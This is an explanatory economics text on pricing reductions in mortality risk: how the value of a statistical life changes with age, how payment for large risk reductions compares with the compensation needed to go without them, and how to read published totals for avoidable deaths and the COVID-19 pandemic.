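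The evidence is mixed on whether older people would pay less to reduce their risk of death. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 survey studies and found their results split. Among the studies that found a decline, estimates of its size varied widely. A One Health Trust summary (2010) reports only weak support for a decline, and only after age 70. It also reports that people with cancer or chronic heart or lung disease would pay at least as much as people without these illnesses, which is hard to reconcile with valuing sick people's remaining years at a lower rate because of their poor health.

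Newer studies disagree on how the VSL changes with age. The OECD review cites a study of American car purchases in which the VSL rises and then falls with age, ranging from $1.9 million to $19.2 million. A French study that combined wages with workers' medical histories found a decline with age, while a Japanese survey found only a weak relationship, perhaps because older people in Japan have accumulated so much wealth. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* adds that it is unclear whether the same patterns hold in low- and middle-income countries.

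Kniesner and Viscusi describe one American survey that extends into very old age. It asked adults about treatments that would lower the risk of dying from asthma, and the implied VSL was $9.4 million at 66, $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. If this pattern is typical, WTP eventually falls with age, but later and less steeply than a constant VSLY implies.

Children cannot sensibly answer such questions, so researchers ask their parents. Some surveys find that parents value a reduction in their child's risk about twice as much as the same reduction in their own, and one review found ratios as high as 4.66. Kniesner and Viscusi are sceptical, with some reason. In one French survey, parents valued their child's safety at 2.6 times their own and that of other adults in the household at 2.5 times. That looks more like concern for one's family than a special value on childhood. In 2023,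 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission nevertheless proposed doubling the VSL for children. Kniesner and Viscusi point out that the value would then drop by 75% at a person's eighteenth birthday, from $24.6 million to the $6.1 million in the wage data.

Adjustments for old age have been more controversial. When EPA analysed its Clear Skies air-pollution proposal in the early 2000s, it tried valuing the prevention of deaths among people over 65 at 37% less, based on a British survey. About three-quarters of the deaths the policy was expected to prevent were in that age group, and the adjustment cut the estimated benefits from $48.2 billion to $34.7 billion. EPA dropped the adjustment after a public outcry.

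A similar adjustment reappeared in EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage from greenhouse gases. EPA divided a VSL by the life expectancy of a person of median age to get about $326,000 per year of life, then multiplied that by the years people of other ages had left. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this implies a VSL of $24.8 million at birth and $2.8 million at 80. They object that EPA should have discounted the years and that the VSLY rises with age.

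The objection about discounting is weaker than it seems. EPA both divided and multiplied by undiscounted years, so a person of median age gets the original VSL with or without discounting, though discounting would have raised the values for older people. The other objection is sound for people in their fifties, but extending it to people in their eighties goes well beyond the wage data.

Kniesner and Viscusi recommend using the average VSL at nearly every age, and an age-specific VSLY when a policy extends life only very briefly. The OECD does not adjust for age. Both have practical reasons, since the evidence is thin and age-based rules are hard to apply. But the wage data suggest that a single VSL is too high for the youngest workers and too low for middle-aged workers. Using one VSL for everyone is partly a decision to treat people of different ages alike, and WTP alone does not justify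 that decision.

### Pricing gains in life expectancy

Governments use all three units. The British Treasury, for instance, recommends a VSL, a VSLY and a value per QALY, which were developed separately in transport, environmental and health policy. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026) propose deriving all three values from the same people's answers to a single survey, using gains in life expectancy as the common measure.

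A one-year risk figure does not show how much life expectancy a person gains when the risk falls. Nielsen and colleagues calculate that lowering the risk of death by 4 in 10,000 for one year adds 2.25 days of life expectancy for a 70-year-old and 7.46 days for a 30-year-old. In both cases, only 0.15 days comes from the better chance of living through that year, which they call the "safety effect". The rest is the "survivor effect", which comes from the years the person may live afterwards.

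Their survey would ask each person to make three judgements about the same non-fatal illness, which lasts a year if untreated:

1. How much would you pay for a quick and complete cure?
2. If the only treatment might kill you but would otherwise cure you at once, what is the highest risk of death you would accept? Multiplying this risk by the person's life expectancy gives a gain in life expectancy that he or she considers as good as the cure.
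3. How many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the illness? The answer shows how many QALYs the cure is worth.

Suppose someone with 15 years left would pay $36,000 for the cure and accept a 1.2% risk of death. The VSL is $36,000 divided by 0.012, or $3 million. The equivalent gain in life expectancy is 0.18 years, so the VSLY is $200,000. If the person's normal health is 92% as good as full health, the cure is worth about 0.166 QALYs, and the value per QALY is about $217,000, higher than the VSLY because a QALY is a year in full health, which is better than this person's normal year. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the two values are equal only when normal health is full health.

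This would fix a problem with how analysts now convert a VSL into a value per QALY. They have to take health weights from a different group of people, and they cannot see what future health the original respondents had in mind. The new survey would specify that future health. But the proposal has not yet been tried on respondents, and its proof assumes that people maximise expected utility and value each extra year of life as much as the one before.

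It also covers only risk reductions that last for one period. In earlier experiments, people cared how a given gain in life expectancy came about, such as whether their risk fell now or later in life. A single VSLY would therefore be wrong for some policies even if every respondent had answered perfectly. Nielsen and colleagues suggest using these preferences to calculate separate VSLYs for longer-lasting reductions.

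The proposal also doesn't settle how to value risk reductions for people of different ages. Nielsen and colleagues say that their framework makes the three values consistent for each individual but includes no recommendation on how to apply them across a population. If a government averaged the survey's results into one VSL of $10 million and one VSLY of $250,000, the benefit to the person with 10 years left would still be $1,000 using the VSL and $250 using the VSLY.

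## Why large risk reductions cannot be priced at the rate for small ones

The VSL, as explained earlier, is the slope of a curve at a single point. A typical policy might change a person's risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, the example Pega and colleagues give. That moves the person so little along the curve that its slope hardly changes.

Eliminating preventable deaths can require a much larger reduction in risk. In the polluted city described earlier, reaching the frontier would cut the annual risk of death for people in their early seventies from 30 to 12 in 1,000. Pandemics involve changes in risk of a similar size. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) starts from an early projection that 2.2 million Americans would die if the country did nothing. The average risk would be about 7 in 1,000, and much higher for older people.

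### From a slope to a step

Suppose a person has income w for the year, survives it with probability p, and gets no satisfaction from money left behind at death. A programme raises the chance of survival by δ. The most the person would pay for it, C, leaves expected utility where it was:

(p + δ)·u(w − C) = p·u(w)

To get numbers from this equation, an analyst has to choose a utility function. One that fits the evidence on small risks is u(w) = w^(1/160), because it makes the VSL

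u(w) / [p·u′(w)] = 160·w / p

or about 160 times annual income for someone who will very probably survive. Verguet, Bolongaita and colleagues (2024), in *The economic value of reducing mortality due to noncommunicable diseases and injuries*, use this multiple for the United States, and the figures that Pega and colleagues use for 2024 imply 156. Solving the first equation for the payment, as a share of income, gives

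C / w = 1 − [p / (p + δ)]^160

The exponent means that nearly all of this person's utility comes from being alive, so losing half of the year's income lowers utility by only 0.43%. This person would therefore accept having the year's income halved twice in exchange for a programme that raises their chance of survival by 1%.

The table compares the payment with the risk reduction multiplied by a constant VSL of 160 times income. In each row the programme removes the whole risk, so p is 0.9999, 0.999 or 0.99. The last column, explained below, is the compensation the person would need to go without the programme. All figures are percentages of annual income.

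| Risk reduction δ | Constant rate | Most the person would pay | Compensation to go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.6 | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 16 | 14.8 | 17.4 |
| 0.01 | 160 | 80 | 399 |

The constant rate is almost exactly right for a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 and only 8% too high for 1 in 1,000. It reaches the person's whole income at 1 in 160. At 1 in 100 it gives 160% of income, which nobody living on that income could pay, while the model gives 80%. For the city's residents in their early seventies, the constant rate gives 288% of income and the model gives about 95%.

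An analyst who knows only the number of expected deaths averted cannot tell how large this error is. A hundred could mean a risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 for a million people or 1 in 100 for 10,000 people. At the constant rate, both are worth 16,000 annual incomes. In the model, the million people would together pay about 15,900 annual incomes, and the 10,000 people about 8,000. Many published totals use the constant rate. Verguet and colleagues instead lower the price as the risk reduction grows, as do Chang, Stevens and colleagues in *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality*.

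Hammitt distinguishes two reasons why the price falls. First, a safer person is more likely to be alive to miss the money. This can lower the VSL at most in proportion to the ratio of the old survival probability to the new one, or by 1% for a step from 0.99 to 1. Second, the person gets poorer while paying. Someone who has paid 80% of their income has a VSL of only 32 times their original income. Almost all of the difference between 160% and 80% therefore comes from the limit that income sets on willingness to pay.

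People will pay less per unit of risk for a large reduction than for a small one, which Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call the "high-payment" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*. People living near a toxic waste dump might together pay $1 million to eliminate one-tenth of an expected death. A single resident who faced the whole one-in-ten risk would be unlikely to pay $1 million to eliminate it, and most people do not have $1 million.

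### Paying for the safer world or being paid to do without it

The same gain looks very different when the person receives money instead of paying it. The compensation A that would make up for going without the programme solves

p·u(w + A) = (p + δ)·u(w)

so that A / w = [(p + δ) / p]^160 − 1. For a risk of 1 in 10,000 the result is 1.61% of income, against a payment of 1.59%. For a risk of 1 in 100 it is 399%, or about five times the payment.

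A person who already lived in the safer world would ask for the same 399% to accept a risk of 1 in 100. The two figures compare the same pair of worlds but differ because one starts from the more dangerous world and the other from the safer one. This follows from the earlier distinction between compensating and equivalent variation. An economist who reports that people would pay 80% of their income for a world without a given set of deaths could just as correctly report that they would need an extra four years' income to go without it.

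The gap does not depend on the exponent of 1/160. Hammitt and Treich prove, for the general model with a bequest, that willingness to pay rises less than in proportion to the risk reduction, while the compensation for going without it rises at least in proportion. If an extra dollar were worth the same at every level of income, the compensation would be exactly proportional. It grows faster here because each further dollar adds less to the utility of someone who is already getting richer. (Where the alternative is certain death, no sum may be enough.)

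People also ask for more than this theory implies when very little is at stake. In the typical experiment that *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* describes, some people name the price at which they would give up a coffee mug, and others say what they would pay for one. The selling price is usually much higher. A mug costs too little to make anyone appreciably poorer, so limited income cannot explain the gap. The same cause may also widen the gap for risks to life, in which case the model understates that gap.

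The choice of counterfactual affects the price as well as the number of deaths. The Harvard Center for Health Decision Science's *Valuing COVID Mortality Risks* says researchers are not always clear whether they are comparing the pandemic with a world that never had the virus, or one policy with the measures already in place. The first comparison usually involves a much larger change in risk, and so a lower price per unit of risk.

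### Why causes do not add up

Suppose the annual risk of 1 in 100 comes from two causes, each responsible for 5 in 1,000. Removing either one alone raises the chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.995, for which the person would pay about 55% of income. Estimates from two separate studies, one for each cause, would therefore add up to 111% of income, although the person would pay 80% to remove both.

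Most of the discrepancy arises because the second payment comes out of income already reduced by the first. After paying 55% of their income to remove one cause, the person has 45% left and would pay a little over half of that, about 25% of the original income, to remove the other. If someone else had paid to remove the first cause, the person would still pay 55% to remove the second. A ministry that adds up what people would pay to cure each disease separately is in effect counting the same income several times.

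Adding the amounts for separate causes of death overstates the total when the analyst asks what a person would pay to remove each cause, but understates it when the analyst asks what compensation the person would need to go without each removal. The person would need 124% of income to go without the removal of either cause alone, which adds up to 248% for the two, but 399% to go without the removal of both.

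### Why one cure can raise the value of another

Over a lifetime there is an opposing effect. Suppose half of a group will die of heart disease at 60 and the rest of cancer at 70, and that anyone who escapes both will live to 80. A cure for heart disease gives the first half ten more years, an average gain of five. A cure for cancer gives the second half ten more years, again an average gain of five. With both cures everybody lives to 80 and the average gain is 15 years, because people saved from heart disease at 60 live to benefit from the cancer cure at 70.

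Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, derive the general result from a model in which people save, borrow and buy annuities (contracts that pay an income for life). If one medical advance lowers deaths from disease A and another lowers deaths from disease B, the amount by which each raises the value of the other is

∫ v(t)·S(t)·Γ_A(t)·Γ_B(t) dt

Here v(t) is the value of a year of life at age t, S(t) is the discounted chance of living to that age, and the two Γ terms are the proportional increases in that chance from each advance. None of these is negative at the ages that matter, so the expression is positive. Murphy and Topel estimate that the fall in American death rates after 1970 raised the value of further progress by about 18%.

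They derive this result without accounting for the effect of payment on wealth. That effect made eliminating two causes together worth less than the sum of their separate values in the one-year example. Someone who had to buy both cures would gain more years from the second than it would have brought alone, but would have less money to spend on it. Whether the total for all causes is above or below the sum of the separate values depends on the ages at which the diseases kill and on how much people have to give up.

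People's behaviour may strengthen the link between cures. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) reason that people don't put effort into avoiding a disease if something else will probably kill them first. Protecting them from the most immediate danger gives them a reason to guard against the others. In data on the United Nations' Expanded Program on Immunization, they find evidence of such effects between biologically unrelated causes of death. If they are right, a vaccine can save more people than the deaths from its own disease would suggest. In a later paper, *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, three of the same economists conclude that judging health programmes one disease at a time may seriously understate what they achieve.

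### Would anyone pay 80%?

The one-year example leaves out saving and borrowing. A person facing a single dangerous year could draw on savings or future earnings, and might well pay more than a year's income to escape it. According to Hammitt, the median American household in 2016 had an income of about $60,000 and wealth of about $95,000, or $30,000 excluding its home. That wealth could help pay for protection from a rare hazard such as a pandemic. It would cover little of the cost of cleaner air or safer roads, which people would have to pay for every year, so income remains the effective limit for lasting changes.

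A more serious weakness is the utility function. The exponent of 1/160 gives the right slope for small risks, but there is no independent evidence that the curve bends at the right rate further along. Another function could have the same initial slope and give a very different payment for a risk of 1 in 100.

Hammitt shows how much this matters by assuming an income elasticity of the VSL (the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1%) instead of a utility function. With an elasticity of 1, his formula has the same form as the one above. The table shows what a person with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million would pay for three risk reductions, starting from a 99% chance of surviving the year.

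| Risk reduction | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 3 | Elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

The first row barely changes from column to column, so even excellent data on small risks could not show which column is right for large ones. Most estimates of the elasticity are at or below 1, and 3 is at the high end. But these estimates come from comparing people with different incomes or one country at different dates, and none of the people studied had just spent most of their money on safety.

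Hammitt finds the $48,600 payment implausible. American households with incomes of about $60,000 spend an average of $18,600 a year on housing, $7,200 on food and $4,000 on utilities. Someone who paid $48,600 would have $11,400 left, which would cover food and utilities but not housing.

One explanation is that people keep mental accounts, setting aside a share of their income for health and safety and refusing to spend more. If they set aside 20%, they will never pay more than that, however large the risk reduction. The elasticity with respect to the money they are willing to use is then five times the usual estimate. Another possibility is that the model is right and people would spend all they have to avoid a risk of 1 in 100.

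Hammitt cites some evidence for the second view. By one estimate, medical spending accounts for more than 60% of personal bankruptcies in the United States. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues, respondents imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of a cure and of staying solvent. On average, they gave an increase in the chance of a cure five times as much weight as an equal increase in the chance of staying solvent. Neither finding is conclusive, because patients often do not know what treatment will cost when they agree to it, and the survey asked respondents to imagine that they were already dying. About a tenth of respondents also seemed to prefer a cure alone or solvency alone to having both.

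The 80% is best read as an illustration of how wrong the constant rate can be. The payment must certainly stay below what a person can raise, but how far below is still an open question.

### People already at high risk

The dead-anyway effect raises the amount that people already in danger will pay for a given reduction in risk. In the example, the VSL is 160 times income, divided by the probability of survival, so for someone with an even chance of dying it is 320 times income.

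Pratt and Zeckhauser use Russian roulette to show how the initial risk affects willingness to pay. Most people think removing the only bullet from a six-chamber gun is more valuable than reducing four bullets to three, though each lowers the risk of death by one in six. But a rational player with no use for money after death should pay more to go from four bullets to three, because the remaining bullets leave a one-half chance of dying and having no use for any money saved.

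The effect is strong only at very high risks, and income soon limits it. In Hammitt's example, a person with $60,000 would pay $992 for a reduction of 1 in 10,000 when the chance of survival is 99%, and $1,950 when it is 50%. For a reduction of 1 in 100, the payment rises only from $48,600 to $57,700, because the person has little left to spend. The city's residents in their early seventies have a 97% chance of surviving the year, so the effect raises their VSL by only about 3%.

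A patient with a fatal disease may sensibly spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure. The patient will pay this much because money is worth little to someone who is likely to die, and survival is worth no more to them than to anyone else. Pratt and Zeckhauser therefore argue that a government should not pay the same price, since public money comes from people who will mostly survive and have other uses for it.

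The effect also depends on money being worth more in life than in death. *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Breyer and Felder, 2005) questions this assumption. If a parent whose family lives on his or her wages can't buy life insurance, an extra dollar may be worth more to the family after the parent's death than before it. A higher risk of death then makes money more valuable, so the parent would pay less per unit of risk. With perfect insurance, willingness to pay still rises with risk for people without heirs, but not for the reason given in the original argument. Annuities cost less for people who are unlikely to live long, so their savings buy a higher income and each dollar matters less to them.

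The evidence, like the theory, is mixed. Breyer and Felder report a 1987 survey in which people usually offered more when their initial risk was smaller, the opposite of what the dead-anyway effect predicts. Lakdawalla and Reif (2023), in *Health Risk and the Value of Life*, calculate that sick adults would pay over twice as much per QALY as healthy ones to lower their risk of death. They got this figure by applying a life-cycle model to data on health and medical spending, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what sick people actually paid.

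### Survey answers and the size of the risk

Surveys could in principle trace the whole curve by asking people what they would pay for small, medium and large reductions in risk. In theory, doubling a small reduction from 1 to 2 in 10,000 should almost double the payment, from 1.59% of income to 3.15% in the example.

Most surveys fail this test. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, cite a review of 405 VSL studies in which fewer than 20% found that willingness to pay rose with the size of the risk reduction at all, let alone in proportion to it. They mention the bend of the curve as one possible reason, but for risks this small it can account for only a percent or two. Their other explanation, that respondents cannot make sense of such tiny probabilities, is more likely. A study that Hammitt cites suggests that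 some respondents may name a sum they could spare without disrupting their normal spending.

Herrera-Araujo and colleagues propose asking about reductions of several percentage points instead, since people understand and remember risks of 1 in 100 better than risks of 1 in 1,000. Their answers would then reflect the limit of income and the initial level of risk, so the analyst has to work back to the slope for small changes. For a single fatal risk, the correction is

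VSL = (∂C/∂q + ∂C/∂δ) / (1 − ∂C/∂w)

where q is the initial risk of death. In the one-year example with a risk of 1 in 100, a further unit of risk reduction at the end of the step is worth about 32 times income (∂C/∂δ). The adjustment for initial risk (∂C/∂q) adds 0.3. The person would spend 80 cents of any extra dollar of income on the programme, so the denominator is 0.2. Dividing 32.4 by 0.2 gives about 162 times income, which is the VSL at the starting point.

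In simulations with 5,000 respondents, the usual method of dividing the payment by the risk reduction underestimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) by 30% to 37%, while the corrected method recovered the true value. But the simulations assumed that respondents maximise expected utility. Real people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and the correction does not remove that distortion. A survey would also have to ask people to consider giving up a large part of their income, and would need enough variation in initial risk, risk reduction and income to estimate each term separately.

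## What the published totals compare

Published values for longer lives range from about 2% of a year's income to several times a country's annual output. The largest compare the world as it is to one where a disease has been permanently eliminated, while the smallest compare a single year to the same year with fewer deaths from one cause. Economists also use different methods to value these changes, so two totals can be far apart without either being wrong.

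### A century of longer lives

National income accounts measure what an economy produces but not how long people live to enjoy it. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Health of Nations*, gives the example of two countries with an income of $20,000 per head. They count as equally well off even if people in one live long and healthy lives and people in the other die young. The accounts include medical care, which rose from 5.1% of American consumer spending in 1959 to 15.3% in 1998, but they measure it by doctor visits and days in hospital, not by its effect on health. Nordhaus proposes a measure called "health income", which subtracts medical spending from consumption and adds the value of people's health gains.

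To price longer life, Nordhaus starts with a person who consumes the same amount c every year and faces the same death rate μ at every age. Life expectancy T is then 1/μ. Nordhaus measures the utility of a year, u(c), in dollars' worth of goods, and sets it to zero at the level of consumption where a person would not care whether he or she lived or died. Without discounting, a permanent change in the death rate is worth the following amount of extra consumption every year:

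dc = −T·u(c)·dμ

If the death rate falls by 1%, people live about 1% longer, and the gain is worth 1% of u(c) a year. If a year of life is worth three times what a person consumes in it, this gain is as good as a 3% rise in consumption. Adding up lifetime consumption would put the gain at only 1%, and Nordhaus finds that this method generally undervalues longer life.

Estimating the size of u(c) requires evidence on the value per statistical life (VSL), which comes mostly from studies of wages in dangerous jobs. The estimates that Nordhaus considers serious range from $0.6 million to $13.5 million. Using a value from this literature, he concludes that longer lives raised American economic welfare over the twentieth century by about as much as the growth in all other goods and services did.

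The total compares the United States at the start of the twentieth century with the United States at its end. The difference is enormous, since nearly 18% of American boys born in 1900 died before their first birthday. But the dollar value placed on survival comes from workers whose jobs carried a risk of death between 1 and 50 in 100,000 a year, so the result depends heavily on the model used to get from such small risks to such a large change. The total is also not the return on medical care, because airbags, exercise and campaigns against smoking lengthened lives too.

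Murphy and Topel use the same approach but let income, consumption and death rates change with age. The value of a year of life at age t is

v(t) = u/u_c − c(t) + y(t)

Here u is the utility of that year and u_c is the utility of one more dollar of consumption, so u/u_c is the year's utility in dollars. A survivor also has to pay for what he or she consumes, c(t), and earns an income, y(t). The value of the rest of a person's life at age a, which is the VSL in this model, adds up the years:

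V(a) = ∫ v(t)·S(t, a) dt

where S(t, a) is the discounted chance of living from age a to age t.

Murphy and Topel count leisure as part of income and value it at the wage, which more than doubles a typical worker's income. If each dollar's worth of consumption also brings a dollar's worth of surplus enjoyment, a year of life is worth over four times what the person earns. A typical man earns about $45,000 a year at his peak, so by this measure a year of his life is worth more than $180,000. Forty such years, discounted at 3%, are worth a little over $4 million.

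To value an improvement in health, they multiply v(t)·S(t, a) at each age by the proportional rise in the chance of reaching that age, and add up the results. Very different totals come out of this one formula, depending on which death rates go in:

| American death rates | Compared with | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| In 2000 | In 1900 | Over $1.2 million per person |
| In 2000 | In 1970 | About $3.2 trillion for each year from 1970 to 2000 |
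| With 1% fewer cancer deaths, permanently | Without this change | Nearly $500 billion |
| With a cure for cancer | Without a cure | About $50 trillion |

The $3.2 trillion is the amount that longer lives added to national wealth each year, where wealth includes the value today of years that people can expect to live later. Progress against heart disease accounts for half of it. The total equals about half of GDP, but it is not output or income. The cancer figures are present values for all current and future Americans, so dividing them by one year's GDP would be misleading.

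The value of a cure is also about 100 times the value of a 1% reduction. The price per unit of risk is therefore nearly the same for a small improvement as for a cure, although people who had to pay for the cure would have much less left to spend. The 1% figure is safer, and Murphy and Topel use it sensibly. They calculate that spending another $100 billion on cancer research would break even if it had a one in five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1% and otherwise achieved nothing.

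### The $16 trillion virus

In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, Cutler and Summers (2020) compared the United States in the pandemic with how it would have been without one. They assumed the pandemic would last until the autumn of 2021 and estimated the loss at about $16 trillion, or roughly 90% of a year's GDP. This consisted of $7.6 trillion in lost output, $4.4 trillion for early deaths (625,000 expected deaths at $7 million each), $2.6 trillion for lasting damage to survivors' health, and $1.6 trillion for anxiety and depression.

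Deaths make up only a little over a quarter of the total. The total also combines two different kinds of quantity. Lost output is money that people would have earned, while the other $8.5 trillion is the dollar value of harms that aren't traded in a market. Adding them is a reasonable way to measure how much worse off people were, provided that the lost output excludes what the dead would have earned, since willingness to pay (WTP) to stay alive already covers it. But comparing the sum with GDP could lead readers to think that the economy shrank by 90%.

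Cutler and Summers used one VSL for everybody, although COVID-19 mostly killed old people. With the constant value per life year from the comparison by Robinson, Sullivan and Shogren described earlier, the $4.4 trillion would fall by 58%, to about $1.8 trillion. Cutler and Summers compared the pandemic with a world that never had the virus, so their total doesn't measure what a vaccine or a lockdown was worth, because each would have prevented only some of the loss.

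### One year at the frontier

The broadest of these totals covers the whole world and every cause of death. In *The economic value of reducing avoidable mortality*, Chang, Stevens and colleagues (2024) compare each population's death rates with frontier mortality. They find that 69% of the deaths in 2019, or 40 million, were avoidable by this benchmark. They value avoiding these deaths at 23% of annual income, with regional figures from 19% in China to 34% in sub-Saharan Africa.

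The 23% is the share of one year's income that people would give up to live that year at the frontier. Someone who wanted to stay there would have to pay again each year.

In *The Economic Value Associated with Avoidable Mortality*, Verguet, Bolongaita and colleagues apply the same method to separate causes of death and describe how they build the frontier. They use only countries with at least 5 million people and reliable death registration. For each age group, they take the 10th percentile of those countries' death rates rather than the minimum, because the lowest rate in any one year may be partly due to chance. They then project the frontier to 2050 from its 2010–2019 trend.

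The frontier is the same for men and women, except for breast and cervical cancer. Women generally die at lower rates, so men's rates are further above the frontier, and Chang and colleagues find that the value is about 37% higher for men. Some of men's disadvantage may be biological. If so, the method counts as avoidable some deaths that no policy could prevent.

The frontier's death rates also fall, so a country whose rates fall at the same pace stays proportionally as far behind, however many lives it has saved. Chang and colleagues consider a scenario of fast but plausible progress in which the world halves the gap between its projected life expectancy and the frontier's by 2050. The value after that progress is 14% of annual income.

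### Pricing the gap

Verguet and colleagues start from a VSL of 160 times income per head in the United States. They convert it for each other country, C, with an income elasticity ε:

VSL_C = VSL_US × (Y_C / Y_US)^ε

where Y is income per head. They set ε at 1.2 for countries poorer than the United States and 0.8 for richer ones. An elasticity above 1 means that the VSL falls faster than income as one moves to poorer countries, so the multiple of income falls too. An elasticity below 1 means that it rises more slowly than income in richer countries, which lowers the multiple there as well. The United States therefore has the highest multiple in the world. In sensitivity tests, Verguet and colleagues use an elasticity of 1.0 or 1.5 instead. The formula gives these multiples of a country's own income:

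| Income per head | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.2 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US level | 160 | 139 | 113 |
| One-tenth | 160 | 101 | 51 |
| One-fiftieth | 160 | 73 | 23 |

Verguet and colleagues do not let the multiple fall below 20. This floor never matters with an elasticity of 1.2, and with 1.5 it affects only the very poorest countries, those with less than 1/64 of American income.

Estimating a poor country's ratio of VSL to income from the American ratio is the weakest part of the calculation, because few researchers have measured the VSL in poor countries. For a country with one-fiftieth of American income, the VSL in the table ranges from 23 to 160 times income depending on the elasticity, and all three elasticities are reasonable choices.

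Finally, the price per unit of risk falls as the reduction in risk grows, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Heart disease, cancer and injuries

In the journal version of the study by cause, Verguet and colleagues find that diseases of the heart and blood vessels account for a value equal to 2.5% to 7.0% of annual income, depending on the region. They also report how the 2019 figures change when they alter one assumption at a time. The table gives all figures as percentages of annual income. The column headed "Lower VSL" starts from 100 times the average income of OECD countries instead of 160 times American income.

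| Region | Main estimate | ε = 1.0 | ε = 1.5 | Lower VSL | 1% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.0 | 8.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Eurasia and the Mediterranean | 6.8 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| India | 5.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3.9 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| High-income countries | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
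| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The elasticity hardly matters for rich countries, whose incomes are close to the American level, but for sub-Saharan Africa it changes the estimate from 1.3% to 3.5%. A higher discount rate raises the values even though the comparison covers only one year. This is probably because the method gives less weight to people with fewer years left, and discounting narrows that difference. Heart disease mostly kills old people, so giving them more weight raises the total.

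The other causes follow different regional patterns. The total for cancer is 6.2% of income in high-income countries and 5.3% in China, but only 1.7% in sub-Saharan Africa, where infections, deaths in childbirth and early infancy, and malnutrition together come to 20.0% of income. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the total for injuries is 8.8% of income for men and 1.6% for women. Violence and other intentional injuries make up more than half of the men's total.

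Different countries do best on different diseases, so a frontier built cause by cause need not match the one for all causes together. Verguet and colleagues therefore rescale the separate frontiers until they add up to the frontier that Chang and colleagues use. In one test, they replace the 10th percentile with the minimum, and the values barely change. China's figure for heart disease goes from 7.0% to 6.7%, and India's stays at 5.2%. But they keep the rescaling, which holds the overall frontier where it was, so the test shows that the division between causes is stable but not how a more or less demanding frontier would change the total.

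Chang and colleagues intend their figure for all causes as an "envelope", a total that estimates from studies of separate causes should fit within. For sub-Saharan Africa, the values for infections and related conditions, heart disease, cancer and injuries add up to about 29% of income, compared with 34% for all causes.

Verguet and colleagues call the uncertainty in their estimates largely unquantifiable. They changed their assumptions only one at a time, so the table does not show how low or high the values could go if several were wrong together. The ranking of causes within a region changed least in their tests. A health ministry can therefore trust these results more on whether heart disease or cancer causes the larger welfare loss than on whether that loss is worth 3% or 6% of income.

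### From three-quarters of world income to 23%

A quick calculation multiplies the 40 million avoidable deaths by the world average VSL of 3.76 million international dollars from Pega and colleagues, which gives about 150 trillion. Their VSL is 156 times income per head, which implies an average income of about 24,100 international dollars and, for 8.12 billion people, a world income of about 196 trillion. The avoidable deaths would then be worth 77% of world income, more than three times the 23% that Chang and colleagues published.

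The difference in years explains none of this. The deaths are from 2019 and the price is from 2024, but the price is a fixed multiple of income, so the choice of year changes the total and world income in the same proportion. Population has a small effect, since dividing the 40 million deaths by the 7.8 billion people alive in 2019 raises the share from 77% to 80%.

The rest comes from how each method values the deaths. Pega and colleagues use an elasticity of 1, which sets the VSL at the same multiple of income in every country, while an elasticity of 1.2 sets a lower multiple in poor countries. The quick calculation also uses one value for all ages and for risk reductions of any size. It values every death at the world average, although death rates are higher in poor countries, where the VSL is lower.

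The table shows how these differences combine in a made-up population of 1,000 people with equal incomes, 100 of them old and 900 younger. Moving to the frontier would avert 3.5 expected deaths a year among the old and 1.5 among the rest. The total of 5 is close to the world average. The table applies the one-year formula from the previous section, and each row changes one thing while keeping the changes above it.

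| Method | Share of income |
|---|---|
| 160 times income for every expected death averted | 80% |
| The price falls as the reduction in risk grows | 31% |
| The multiple is 124, as an elasticity of 1.2 implies at the world's average income | 27% |
| Old people's multiple is 37% of that, as for 10 discounted years of life against 40 | 25% |

The second row makes the largest difference because the old people's risk falls by 35 in 1,000. At the constant rate, each of them would pay 560% of a year's income, but the formula limits the payment to just under 100%.

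How much of the gap each assumption explains depends on the order in which they are applied. If the adjustment for age came first, it would reduce the share from 80% to 45%, and the falling price would explain less of the gap. The age split is invented, so 25% is close to the published figure partly by luck. But the example shows that an economist can accept the same deaths and the same American VSL and report either 80% or 25% of income.

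### Neither lost output nor a budget

Most of the value of 23% of income lies in being alive, which no one sells, so the figure does not mean that the world would produce 23% more if it reached the frontier. Chang and colleagues find more avoidable deaths among older adults than among children, adolescents or younger adults, and many older adults have retired. Retired people who survived would add to the population without adding much to output. Income per head could even fall, although the people who survived would be much better off.

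The 23% is the most that people would pay for the frontier, which nobody can sell them. It is not money that a government could collect and spend on health. People already spend their incomes on food, rent and everything else, including the medical care that keeps death rates as low as they are. A 23% tax would leave them worse off if it bought anything less than the frontier, and no better off if it bought all of it, because WTP is by definition the payment that offsets the whole gain.

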